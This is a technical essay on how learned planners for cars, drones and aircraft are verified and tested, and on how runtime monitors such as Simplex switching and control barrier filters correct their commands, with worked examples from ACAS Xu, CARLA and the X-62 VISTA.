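For a planner that works from camera images, describing the input region may be harder than solving the verification problem. ACAS Xu has five inputs with physical meanings, so an analyst can translate "close and head-on" directly into numbers, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is crossing at dusk" as a range for each pixel. Most of the competition's image problems are therefore about whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can alter the result, which has little to do with the contexts in an STPA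 table.

One way to verify a network that responds to camera images is to put an image generator in front of it. A competition problem does this for an aircraft taxiing on an airfield. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and turns them into a picture for the controller. A proof over a region of these four inputs covers every picture the generator can make from that region, but a real camera might produce others.

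### From one output to the whole loop

A valid proof about one output may establish little about safety. In the third ACAS Xu property, the aircraft approach each other at no less than 1,940 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. If they are exactly head-on at the same altitude, a strong turn that starts immediately moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways before they meet. Withholding "clear of conflict" is correct, but by then the network's advice is almost useless. A safe system would have to order the turn much earlier. Katz and colleagues leave open whether following the networks' advice actually prevents collisions.

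Reachability analysis can answer that question for the closed loop, in which each command changes the planner's next input. It starts with a set of possible states, such as every gap between 36 and 40 m to a stationary car. It finds all the setpoints the planner could send from those states, then uses a model of the vehicle to find all the states that could follow. It repeats these steps from the new set. If no set includes a collision, the planner is safe from those starting states for the period the calculation covers.

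To be valid, each set must include every state that could occur. It may also include impossible states, and these can multiply quickly. Suppose a planner updates once a second and always chooses a speed, in m/s, equal to a quarter of the gap in metres, and the car reaches that speed instantly. From a gap of 36 to 40 m, the speed is between 9 and 10 m/s, and a second later the gap is between 27 and 30 m. A simple calculation that uses only the two ranges also combines the 36 m gap with the 10 m/s speed, which never occur together, and gives 26 to 31 m. After six seconds, the true gap is between 6.4 and 7.1 m, but the calculated range is −0.9 to 14.4 m. The simple calculation therefore can't rule out a collision, although this planner never causes one.

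More advanced tools track which setpoints go with which states. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, represents the sets as zonotopes, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets. Both kinds of set are geometric shapes that preserve links between quantities such as gap and speed. This reduces the excess, though some can still build up over a long manoeuvre.

Another approach is to find a set of safe states and prove that the vehicle, once inside the set, can never leave it. Developers then don't have to follow the vehicle step by step. In one group of competition problems, called cersyve, the proof is for control tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The state of a car in traffic takes far more than six numbers to describe, since each nearby vehicle adds its own position and speed.

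All these closed-loop proofs depend on a model of everything outside the network. If the model assumes braking at 7 m/s², the proof doesn't apply to the wet road where the car could brake at only 4.8 m/s². The model must also assume how other people will behave. If it allows the other ship to do anything, hardly any planner can be proved safe, but if it assumes that ship will hold its course, the proof doesn't cover the panicked turn that cancelled out the first ship's manoeuvre.

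### Proving steering between test cases

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, try to connect a proof about individual images with what happens on the road. They trained four networks to steer a car from a front camera in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. They control only the steering, while a separate controller holds the car at 20 mph.

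At regular positions along the route, the researchers captured a clear image and one in, say, fog, with the camera in exactly the same place. They then blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear)

Here s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for the full fog, so the region depends on one number instead of thousands of pixels. They divided the region into 16 pieces and used bound propagation to find how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. They then averaged this deviation over the route and compared the average with a tolerance.

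The steering tolerance is based on the width of the lane, which leaves the car 0.67 m to spare on each side. A steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by about v²T²Δδ/2L, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and used the same value on the arterial. The resulting tolerance is about 0.84°.

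There were 16 test cases, each with one network, one road and one condition. The four clear cases are uninformative because their deviation is zero by definition. In ten of the other 12, the calculation agreed with the simulated drives. In the remaining two, the arterial network trained on all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed certification. According to the calculation, its average deviation could reach about 1.2 times the tolerance if the fog or darkness varied from place to place in the worst possible way. Simulating every combination of just ten strengths at the arterial's 133 positions would take 10¹³³ drives, whereas the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

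This is a good record for a method that needs so few resources, but a certificate doesn't prove that the car will stay in its lane. The main problem is that averaging can hide a brief, large error. The sampled positions are 1.6 seconds apart. By the researchers' formula, a steering error of ten times the tolerance lasting 1.6 seconds would push the car about 5 m sideways, but would raise the average over 133 positions by less than 8% of the tolerance. Errors to the left and right also cancel, even if they occur on different bends. The researchers first judged each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds of driving, with more closely spaced positions, might be a better compromise.

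The method also allows the weather's effect alone to use the whole tolerance, although the car may already be off-centre in clear conditions. With the same arterial network, the car strayed up to 0.40 m from the lane centre in clear conditions. The method certified the network for low sun, where the car strayed 0.67 m and used almost all the available space, but not for night, where it strayed only 0.30 m.

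The arterial network that trained only in clear conditions had an average deviation of 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog, so it would have passed a check of that condition alone. The deviation peaked at 1.01 when the fog was at 41% strength. With low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. But the car drove in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated deviation was within tolerance, so an intermediate peak can't be the direct cause. The average may have missed a large error somewhere on the route.

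Nobody has yet tested whether the network fails when driving in the intermediate conditions. A blend that is 41% fog may also look different from real thin fog, which fades distant objects more than near ones. Rendering thinner fog in CARLA and driving through it would test both the predicted failure and the blending method.

### Checking each plan as the robot makes it

Engineers can have the robot check each plan before acting on it, instead of verifying the planner in advance. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a small robot that does this, though its planner is hand-written rather than learned. Model checking goes through every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a system. If a sequence breaks a stated rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

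The researchers use the checker to find a way past an obstacle. They give it the rule that no sequence of manoeuvres gets the robot past. If the rule is false, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that works, and the robot carries it out. The model contains only a snapshot of the robot's immediate surroundings, which keeps the number of sequences small.

Delay was the main problem. In an earlier system for a simulated car, checking took about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and passing messages between programs brought the total to about 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 cm in 20 milliseconds and 42 m in 3 seconds. Chandler and colleagues wrote a small checker directly into a robot's code, which removed the need to compile a new model for each plan. Using a low-powered computer, the robot planned several steps ahead to get out of a cul-de-sac and around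 a free-standing obstacle. It did significantly better than a robot that planned one step at a time, which can easily get stuck in a corner.

The plans are valid only if nothing else moves, the robot carries out its commands within a set margin of error, and the noise in its laser rangefinder stays within known limits. The first assumption makes the method unsuitable for most traffic. The method also only gets the robot past nearby obstacles, not to a destination. But the approach would suit a learned planner in one respect, because checking a proposed path doesn't require knowing how the planner produced it.

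### Scenarios and the search for failures

Because proofs are limited to small networks and simplified surroundings, developers rely heavily on simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in a test scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another ship approaches from starboard on a collision course in fog". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as 1 to 6 miles for the distance and 8 to 20 knots for the speed. A concrete scenario has one value for each quantity, so a simulator can run it. An unsafe control action includes a context, so it is a natural starting point for a functional scenario.

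Verification can also start from a list of what the vehicle must be able to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 driving behaviours and combines them with operating conditions, grouped into six layers such as road layout, other road users and weather. One resulting test is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. With only five settings per layer, the 21 behaviours would produce 328,125 scenarios.

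Shinde and colleagues describe the list as illustrative. It has no separate entry for stopping for a school bus or obeying a police officer's hand signals, and Waymo has issued recalls over both. A hazard analysis can add behaviours like these to the list and show which combinations to test most, such as those in which two of the planner's goals conflict.

Choosing scenario values at random wastes most of the runs on easy encounters, so developers often search for difficult ones. An evolutionary search runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those in which the vehicle came closest to a collision, changes them slightly and runs them again. Other methods train a second learning system to create difficult situations.

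Hodge and colleagues use language models, run on an ordinary laptop, to write test scenarios for a simulator. One model drafts a scenario from the safety requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings. A second model criticises the draft, and the first revises it before the simulator runs it. Depending on the result, the system then writes a similar scenario or a different one. Afterwards, the researchers group the failures to find the conditions that trigger them. They report that the method finds more hazards than their baselines. Unlike random mutation, a language model can draw on some general knowledge of what might plausibly be in a robot's way.

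A search for failures can show how a planner fails, but it doesn't measure how often the planner will fail on the road. If 30 out of 100 scenarios from a search end in a collision, the rate on the road could still be one in a million, because the search favors scenarios that are likely to cause collisions. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist.

### Whether to believe the simulator

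A simulated failure is usually worth investigating even if the simulator is crude. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which simple simulations exposed real bugs in a robot's navigation software. Engineers can recreate the failure on a test track to see whether it is genuine. A simulated success could also be due to an error in the simulator, but this is harder to check because engineers are unlikely to recreate thousands of successful runs.

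The work on steering shows that developers need to check whether the simulator gives the same result when a test is repeated. CARLA runs on a game engine designed for smooth graphics, so Ghalan and colleagues had to use a fixed time step, make sure each steering command took effect at the right step, and stop the engine from loading scenery detail in the background. They also drove three laps for every test case, which helped them find many errors in their procedure.

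The second is whether the planner reacts to simulated conditions as it would to real ones. Ghalan and colleagues first created fog with a standard formula. The resulting images matched CARLA's fog fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), but the network reacted to them much more strongly than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula. A simulator can therefore look realistic and still be unsuitable for testing a planner. A better test is to give the planner matching real and simulated images and compare the setpoints. The steering study didn't do this with real roads, so its network could also react differently to CARLA's fog than to real fog.

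Vehicle behaviour needs a similar comparison. Developers can drive a manoeuvre on a track, send the same commands in simulation and measure how far the two paths diverge. This would reveal errors such as the 0.3-second brake delay that added 4.2 m to a stop. The results hold only for conditions like those on the track, so a simulator that matches well on dry asphalt still needs a separate check on ice.

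### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a planner completes n test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% refers to the test procedure. A planner with a failure rate above the limit would produce a record with no failures less than 5% of the time.

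For the simulated drone that passed a tree in still air 20 times out of 20, the rule gives an upper limit of 15% on the failure rate. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), gives 14%. A drone that fails at one tree in seven would still pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time. At a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, where the drone failed once in 20 runs, the limit rises to 22%.

The same reasoning works for distance. If failures occur at a constant average rate r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm), which falls to about 5% when m = 3/r. The same formula appears in an annex to ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for the safety of the intended functionality (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event per 100 million miles, developers need 300 million miles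 without an event. Waymo's fleet would take almost three years to drive that far at its late-2025 rate of two million miles a week.

Even a planner twice as safe as the target, with an event every 200 million miles, would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without an event. A longer test of a billion miles could allow up to four events and still give a planner that only just misses the target less than a 5% chance of passing. The planner that is twice as safe would then pass 44% of the time. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate with the same tenfold ratio, in which showing an improvement on one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres takes 6.62 billion kilometres of testing.

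Developers must also set the length of the test before it starts. If they extend it whenever an event occurs, they give an unsafe planner extra chances to pass. Betschinske and colleagues write that, under the standard's approach, the system has failed if an event occurs before the test ends. The developers may then have to modify the system and start a new test, depending on how severe the event could be.

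The calculation also assumes that test miles resemble the miles the vehicle will drive in service. Three hundred million miles in dry, sunny cities would provide little evidence about driving in snow. A planner's failures are also not always independent. If it mishandles one kind of road layout, it may fail several times a day where that layout occurs and never elsewhere.

### Reducing the mileage

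Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, review ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving. One is to count dangerous behaviour instead of the resulting harm. For example, a car that brakes for no reason causes a collision only if another car is close behind and can't stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a car is close behind in one case out of ten, and that it fails to stop in one out of five of those cases. A target of one collision per 100 million miles then allows one needless braking per 2 million miles, and 6 million miles without needless braking are enough to demonstrate that rate.

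The saving is only as reliable as the two fractions, which can depend on the planner. A planner that drives unusually slowly may have cars close behind it more often, so developers who take the fractions from human driving could allow too many needless stops.

A second method estimates separately how often a dangerous situation occurs and how often the planner mishandles it. Suppose recordings show, with 97.5% confidence, that a car meets debris in its lane at most once per 10,000 miles. To keep collisions with debris below one per 100 million miles, the planner must fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. About 37,000 encounters without a failure would show this with 97.5% confidence. Together, the two results would show that the collision rate is below the limit with at least 95% confidence.

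The car would have to drive about 370 million miles on the road to meet debris that many times, so this method alone doesn't reduce the driving needed. Staging the encounters on a track or in simulation would reduce it greatly, but only if the staged debris is as varied and as hard to see as real debris. The method also covers only the situations that someone has thought to list, and each one needs a separate calculation.

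Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods can fully replace road testing and that each has gaps or other serious shortcomings. They rate virtual test driving as not yet ready for this purpose. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements, but the doubts about simulated fog lend them some support.

### After a software change

Strictly, a failure-rate limit calculated from mileage applies only to the software version that drove those miles. The faulty school-bus release was used for nine weeks. At Waymo's weekly mileage, a release used that long covers 18 million miles, and even a perfect record would only show that the failure rate is below about one event per 6 million miles. At that mileage, a company that updates its planner every couple of months will never reach 300 million miles with a single version.

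Most updates leave much of the planner's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful. But Waymo's August 2025 release shows the danger of relying on it. The miles its cars drove before the release provided plenty of evidence about the courtesy feature, but none about how it would respond to the new predictions. Betschinske and colleagues note that there is no established way to adjust an earlier system's failure probabilities for a new one.

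Developers can feed old sensor recordings to the new version and look for changes in its setpoints. This works well for perception and prediction but is less useful for planning, because the recorded drivers can't react when the new planner brakes earlier or takes a different path. Simulation can supply those reactions if the simulated drivers behave realistically.

Proofs also need to be repeated after retraining, because they depend on the network's weights. This takes relatively little effort, since the properties stay the same, and even with 2017 tools the third ACAS Xu property took about 11 minutes per network. Simulated scenarios are also easy to rerun, but developers need to search for new ones too, because the old ones are aimed at the old planner's weaknesses.

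Evidence about the driving environment stays valid longest. A new planner doesn't change how often ladders fall onto motorways, so developers can keep that half of the debris calculation and repeat only the 37,000 encounters. They would have to measure the rate again if the update let the cars drive on different roads or in new conditions.

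## How monitors correct a planner's commands during operation

Test evidence goes out of date when developers update the planner. Runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks each command as the planner sends it, depends much less on the software version because the monitor only has to predict what the command would do to the vehicle. The monitor usually sits between the planner and the tracking controller. If a command would break a safety limit, the monitor either alters it or switches control to a simpler system.

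### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers call the switching design the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely. The design combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple, verified baseline controller, and logic that switches between them. A learned planner can be the high-performance controller. The baseline only has to keep the vehicle safe, so it can be crude. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it might simply brake at 5 m/s².

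Choosing when to switch is difficult because the baseline must still have room to recover. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at the baseline's full 5 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch as soon as it measures a gap of less than 24 m. The planner can hold 15 m/s until then.

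Fighter jets already use a similar system, automatic ground collision avoidance, to protect human pilots. It predicts when an aircraft will hit the terrain, then rolls the wings level and pulls up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*).

Control can also switch too often between the planner and the safe controller. If the planner regains control and immediately repeats the dangerous command, the vehicle may lurch with each switch. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which keep the safe controller in charge until the vehicle meets a stated condition. A latch prevents the lurching but makes every needless intervention last longer.

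### Filtering the command

A safety filter leaves the planner in charge and changes its command only as much as necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a number h calculated from the vehicle's state. As long as h is zero or more, the vehicle is safe and some available command will keep it safe. For the car approaching an obstacle, a suitable function is:

h = d − v²/(2a)

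Here d is the gap, v is the speed and a is the braking available. Since v²/(2a) is the stopping distance, h is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully to a stop. The gap alone would not work as a barrier function, because a car 5 m from an obstacle at 15 m/s has not hit anything but can't stop in time.

With a gap of 28 m, a speed of 15 m/s and available braking of 5 m/s², h is 28 − 22.5 = 5.5 m. The filter limits how quickly h can fall:

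rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the car may use up its margin h. The rate at which h may fall shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

To turn this into a braking command, suppose the car brakes at b m/s². The gap shrinks by v metres per second, while braking shortens the stopping distance by vb/a metres per second. So h changes at a rate of −v + vb/a, and the condition becomes:

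−v + vb/a ≥ −αh, which rearranges to b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second, the car must brake at 5 × (1 − 5.5/15) = 3.2 m/s² or more. The filter therefore raises a braking command of 2 m/s² to 3.2 m/s² but leaves a command of 4 m/s² unchanged. If the planner sends a speed setpoint instead, the filter can get the same effect by lowering it by about 0.32 m/s every tenth of a second. While h is positive, the formula never requires more than the available 5 m/s².

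Engineers choose α to balance early intervention against hard braking. At 15 m/s with α = 1, the filter starts to require braking at a gap of 37.5 m. With α = 0.5, it starts at 52.5 m, which could annoy passengers and the drivers behind. With α = 2, it starts at 30 m and requires only 1.3 m/s² at 28 m, but the car must brake harder later. The switching monitor would not intervene at any of these distances.

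When there are several limits, each gives a condition like the one above. The filter in Hobbs and colleagues' design searches for the command that meets all these conditions while differing as little as possible from the planner's. It measures the difference as the sum of the squared changes to each part of the command.

### When the model is wrong

The proof that h stays positive is valid only for a car whose brakes act instantly. If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, the car travels another 7.5 m before it starts to slow, so the true margin in the same situation is 28 − 7.5 − 22.5 = −2 m. The filter calculates a margin of 5.5 m, but even if it ordered full braking at once, the car would hit the obstacle at about 16 km/h.

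Engineers can include the delay by using h = d − 0.5v − v²/(2a), which reaches zero at a gap of 30 m. They have to know both the delay and the braking deceleration a, which is lower on a wet road. Always assuming wet-road braking would be safer, but the car would slow down unnecessarily early in dry weather.

A similar mismatch appeared in September 2024, when Singletary and colleagues flight-tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the filter's limits in 14 test scenarios. One of the filter's tasks was to keep the load factor, the force that the pilot feels, between 0.2 and 4 g. In the researchers' model, the load factor never overshoots the commanded value, so they only kept the command within those limits. The real aircraft responded in a more complicated way, and the measured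 load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a 100% success rate. The overshoot hardly matters when the limit is meant to keep a pilot comfortable, but it could matter a lot when the limit protects the wings. The researchers suggest leaving a margin or modelling the aircraft's response in more detail.

Guardrails also shows how to build a filter when nobody can write h as a short formula. It simulates what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre now. In these tests, the manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The smallest margin predicted during the turn gives h, provided that the aircraft also completes the turn. The filter then blends the pilot's command with the backup:

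command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

λ is almost zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over. The constant β determines how close to the limit this transition happens. The method needs little enough computation to work with a complicated aircraft model. However, because λ depends only on the aircraft's state, the filter changes even safe commands near a limit.

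When the pilot kept pushing down towards an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, the aircraft stayed above it but bobbed gently as λ rose and fell. Guardrails also began to act some distance above the floor. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by letting the backup take over more firmly, but they preferred to leave the pilot some control.

### Have Leash

Filters still need other protection around them, as Hobbs and colleagues found in their STPA of the formation-flying test, a hypothetical one called Have Leash. A person flies the lead aircraft, and the network flies the wingman, which would be either the X-62 or a specially equipped Learjet with a safety pilot on board. The analysis gives six hazards:

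- H1: The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the terrain.
- H2: It loses control.
- H3: It leaves the permitted airspace.
- H4: It manoeuvres so aggressively that it harms the pilot or exceeds structural limits.
- H5: It does not keep the test data until the crew can retrieve it.
- H6: It does not carry out the planned operations.

The last two threaten the mission rather than anyone's life. H4 is especially relevant to the filter because an emergency turn to avoid the lead aircraft could itself be too violent.

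The network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the filter, which checks them against limits on separation and airspace. If they are unsafe, the filter replaces them with the closest safe commands. The filter then sends its output to a control selector, which passes either these commands or the safety pilot's to the airframe.

A separate envelope protection monitor checks quantities such as speed, angle of attack and load factor, and switches the selector to the pilot's commands if the aircraft leaves a restricted range. The safety pilot watches for everything else, including breaches of the soft constraints used in training, and can ask for control at any time. The arrangement is in effect a filter inside a Simplex system, with a person as the trusted controller.

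In the published diagram, the pilot's request for control goes through the envelope monitor. If that monitor froze, it might block both its own automatic switch and the pilot's request. The filter can signal an error directly to the selector, but only for its own faults. A separate switch from the pilot to the selector would remove the pilot's dependence on the monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues group their requirements for the filter's output into four categories:

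1. The filter must correct any command that would break the separation limit or take the aircraft out of the approved airspace.
2. Its own manoeuvres must respect the aircraft's structure, its flight envelope and the pilot's physical limits.
3. It must act only when necessary.
4. If it fails, or can't find a safe command, the crew and the other systems must follow a contingency plan.

The fourth category includes alerting the pilot and automatically switching control when an error stops the filter from correcting a command. This works for errors that software can detect, such as a program crash or a missing output. It doesn't work if the filter has the wrong position for the lead aircraft, because the filter then calculates an ample separation and detects no error.

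Other requirements address this by covering the data before they reach the filter. Both aircraft must check that the lead's reported position is reasonable, and the lead must sample all the values in a report at the same moment. The wingman must also tolerate small delays. If the lead is flying at 600 feet per second and its last report is half a second old, it has since moved 300 feet, six times the 50-foot gap that the soft constraints require between the lead's tail and the wingman's nose. The filter can estimate the current position from the old one, but the estimate will be wrong if the lead has just turned.

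The analysis also showed that the test could start with no safe command available. If the crew switched on the network while the wingman was too close to the airspace boundary or the lead aircraft, the filter might not be able to prevent a violation. The researchers therefore added a check before each run. They also specified that the crew may change the boundary only while the safety pilot is flying.

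The plan is to test the filter with both a scripted controller and the network, starting with a simulated lead aircraft to avoid risking a real collision. The plan also includes comparing networks trained with and without the filter, because a network that always trains with a filter might learn to rely on it.

### What has flown since

The X-62 has flown under AI control many times since Hobbs and colleagues published their analysis in 2022. In 2023 it flew dogfights against piloted F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the U.S. Air Force. The aircraft's main automatic protection was a switching system. According to The Air Current, the system monitored more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approached one, it disconnected the experimental controller, stabilised the aircraft and handed control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief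 test pilot, told the publication that after the system trips, "things still look like they're going bad initially".

The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI themselves during the dogfights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). The automatic system may still have disconnected it.

The 2024 Guardrails flights tested a barrier-function filter on the same aircraft, but with a human pilot sending the commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied such a filter to a neural network's commands, but only in simulation, using an X-62 model based on flight data. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested neural networks with runtime assurance in flight, on small drones that stood in for spacecraft.

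In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to fly the X-62 through 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which integrated an outside developer's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. The rules sound similar to Have Leash, but Kohler doesn't say whether they filtered commands or switched controllers, or whether they had to intervene.

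In July 2026, DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced that an AI agent had also flown a modified standard F-16, with a pilot on board who could take over by flipping a switch. The announcement gives no details of any automatic filter (DARPA, 2026). The central purpose of Have Leash was to have a barrier-function filter correct a neural network on a full-size aircraft, but none of these accounts describes a filter doing so.

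### Missed and needless interventions

A monitor is a controller with its own process model, so analysts can apply STPA to it as they would to a planner. The monitor can fail to intervene, intervene unnecessarily, intervene too late or hand back control too soon.

A common reason monitors miss dangers is that they use the same sensor as the planner. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety system for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. They formally verified that the system orders a stop whenever it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. But the system reads the same processed laser scan as the navigation software, so both would miss anything absent from that scan, such as an overhanging pipe above the height it covers.

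The verification also leaves out sensor processing and message delivery between programs. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm during a delay of a tenth of a second, so it could hit the obstacle before it starts to brake.

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the planner can lose most of its benefit. Suppose a planner sends a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100 such commands. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous command gets through once every 100,000 hours. If a tenth of the planner's errors come from a sensor fault that also makes the monitor miss them, one gets through about every 9,200 hours. Most of these remaining failures come from the sensor, so a more reliable monitoring program would barely help, and adding a second kind of sensor would help more. Running the monitor independently of the autopilot, as in the NASA drone tests that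 Ancel (2024) describes, protects against a software crash but not against bad data that both receive.

Needless interventions are hard to avoid because monitors check commands so often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, all driving at once, would have more than 100 needless interventions an hour. Some could cause rear-end collisions. But measures that reduce false alarms can delay a necessary intervention, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe.

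Some monitors check whether the input is unfamiliar rather than checking the command. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, propose such a monitor for a simulated line of automated vehicles that read speed-limit signs. The monitor compares the colours in each camera image with those in the training data. It flags the image if a statistical test gives a p-value of 0.01 or less for red, green or blue. The vehicle then stops using the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

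Even if the test is perfectly calibrated, each colour will produce a false alarm in about 1% of ordinary images. The monitor would therefore flag between 1% and 3% of them, depending on how often false alarms for different colours coincide. A graded response makes these false alarms less disruptive. Arshadizadeh and colleagues define six states, from normal driving through caution and slowing down to emergency action and a fallback mode, so a small doubt about a sensor need not lead to hard braking. However, some unfamiliar images are harmless, and the network can also misread familiar ones.

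### Conflicting limits and no safe action

Limits that are reasonable separately can be impossible to satisfy together. In the earlier example, the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 3.2 m/s². If a lorry is close behind and a second limit allows no more than 2 m/s², no command meets both. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit the filter may break and by how much. Otherwise the software might return an error or repeat its last command during an emergency.

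Guardrails avoids this problem in part by combining its position and altitude limits. It uses the smallest margin across them and checks that a single backup turn satisfies every limit. If the turn does, the limits can't conflict during it. However, the filter treats a state as unsafe whenever that turn would fail, even if a different manoeuvre, such as a climb, would succeed.

Two monitors can also conflict. In Have Leash, the filter might command a hard turn to avoid the lead aircraft that exceeds one of the envelope monitor's limits. The envelope monitor would then disconnect the filter mid-turn, leaving the safety pilot with an aircraft on a collision course. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within the envelope monitor's limits, but they leave open how large the buffer between the two should be.

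A barrier function also offers no guarantee if h is already negative. This can happen without any mistake by the filter, for example when a ladder falls from a van 18 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Braking immediately at 5 m/s² wouldn't stop the car in time, but it would reduce the speed at impact to about 24 km/h. A filter designed only to prevent violations might have no rule for this case, so engineers need to specify that it should then reduce the harm by braking fully or steering into a clear lane.

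The right fallback depends on the vehicle and its surroundings. Stopping may be sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. A ship that stops its engines drifts with the current. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so Guardrails uses a turn as its fallback. The fallback also has to remain possible. For example, a car cannot pull onto the hard shoulder while crossing a bridge that has none.

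*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reactive methods, which respond after the vehicle has identified a problem, with proactive ones, which keep a response available for each possible event. Suppose a car is 40 m from a driveway where another vehicle may pull out, and it will be clear in one second whether it does. If the car holds 18 m/s, it will be 22 m away by then but will need 32.4 m to stop. A proactive planner would keep the speed at or below about 15.6 m/s during that second, so that the car could stop if the other vehicle pulled out and continue if it waited.

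The two approaches can be combined, with the planner choosing motions that leave alternatives available and a filter checking each command. Zheng and colleagues found in their review that designers mostly use reactive methods for internal faults, such as a broken sensor, and increasingly use proactive methods for uncertainty about other road users.

Both approaches depend on recognising the situation correctly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a planner might treat another driver's intention as settled once its estimated probability passes a threshold such as 95%. If the forecast is as overconfident as the one in Zoox's 2025 recall, the estimate will pass that threshold too early and the planner will stop preparing for the alternative.

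### Checking whether the mission is still possible

Commands that are each safe on their own can together leave the vehicle with no good options. A delivery drone might avoid every obstacle by a wide margin but use so much battery that it can't reach a landing site. The obstacle filter would not intervene until the drone was already in trouble.

Tsai and Hariri propose a monitor that checks high-level commands before the vehicle carries them out. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would come too close to a collision or the road edge, enter a restricted area, or become unable to reach its checkpoints and destination with the remaining budget. After a rejection, the vehicle slows down and follows its lane.

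The monitor was tested in a simple highway simulator with a rule-based planner. Deliberately introduced faults made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its budget. Each method was tested on the same 108 runs.

| Method | Missions completed | Runs with a mission fault detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, immediate safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
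| Looks ahead, immediate safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Checks the mission without looking ahead | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Looks ahead, checks safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The zeros for the safety-only monitors are expected, since those monitors had no information about the mission. The last two rows make a more informative comparison. The monitor that checked the mission without looking ahead detected many faults but did not increase the number of missions completed, apparently because it detected the faults too late. The proposed monitor also helped when Tsai and Hariri replaced the rule-based planner with a network trained by reinforcement learning. In 36 runs, the network completed 28% of missions alone and 75% with the monitor.

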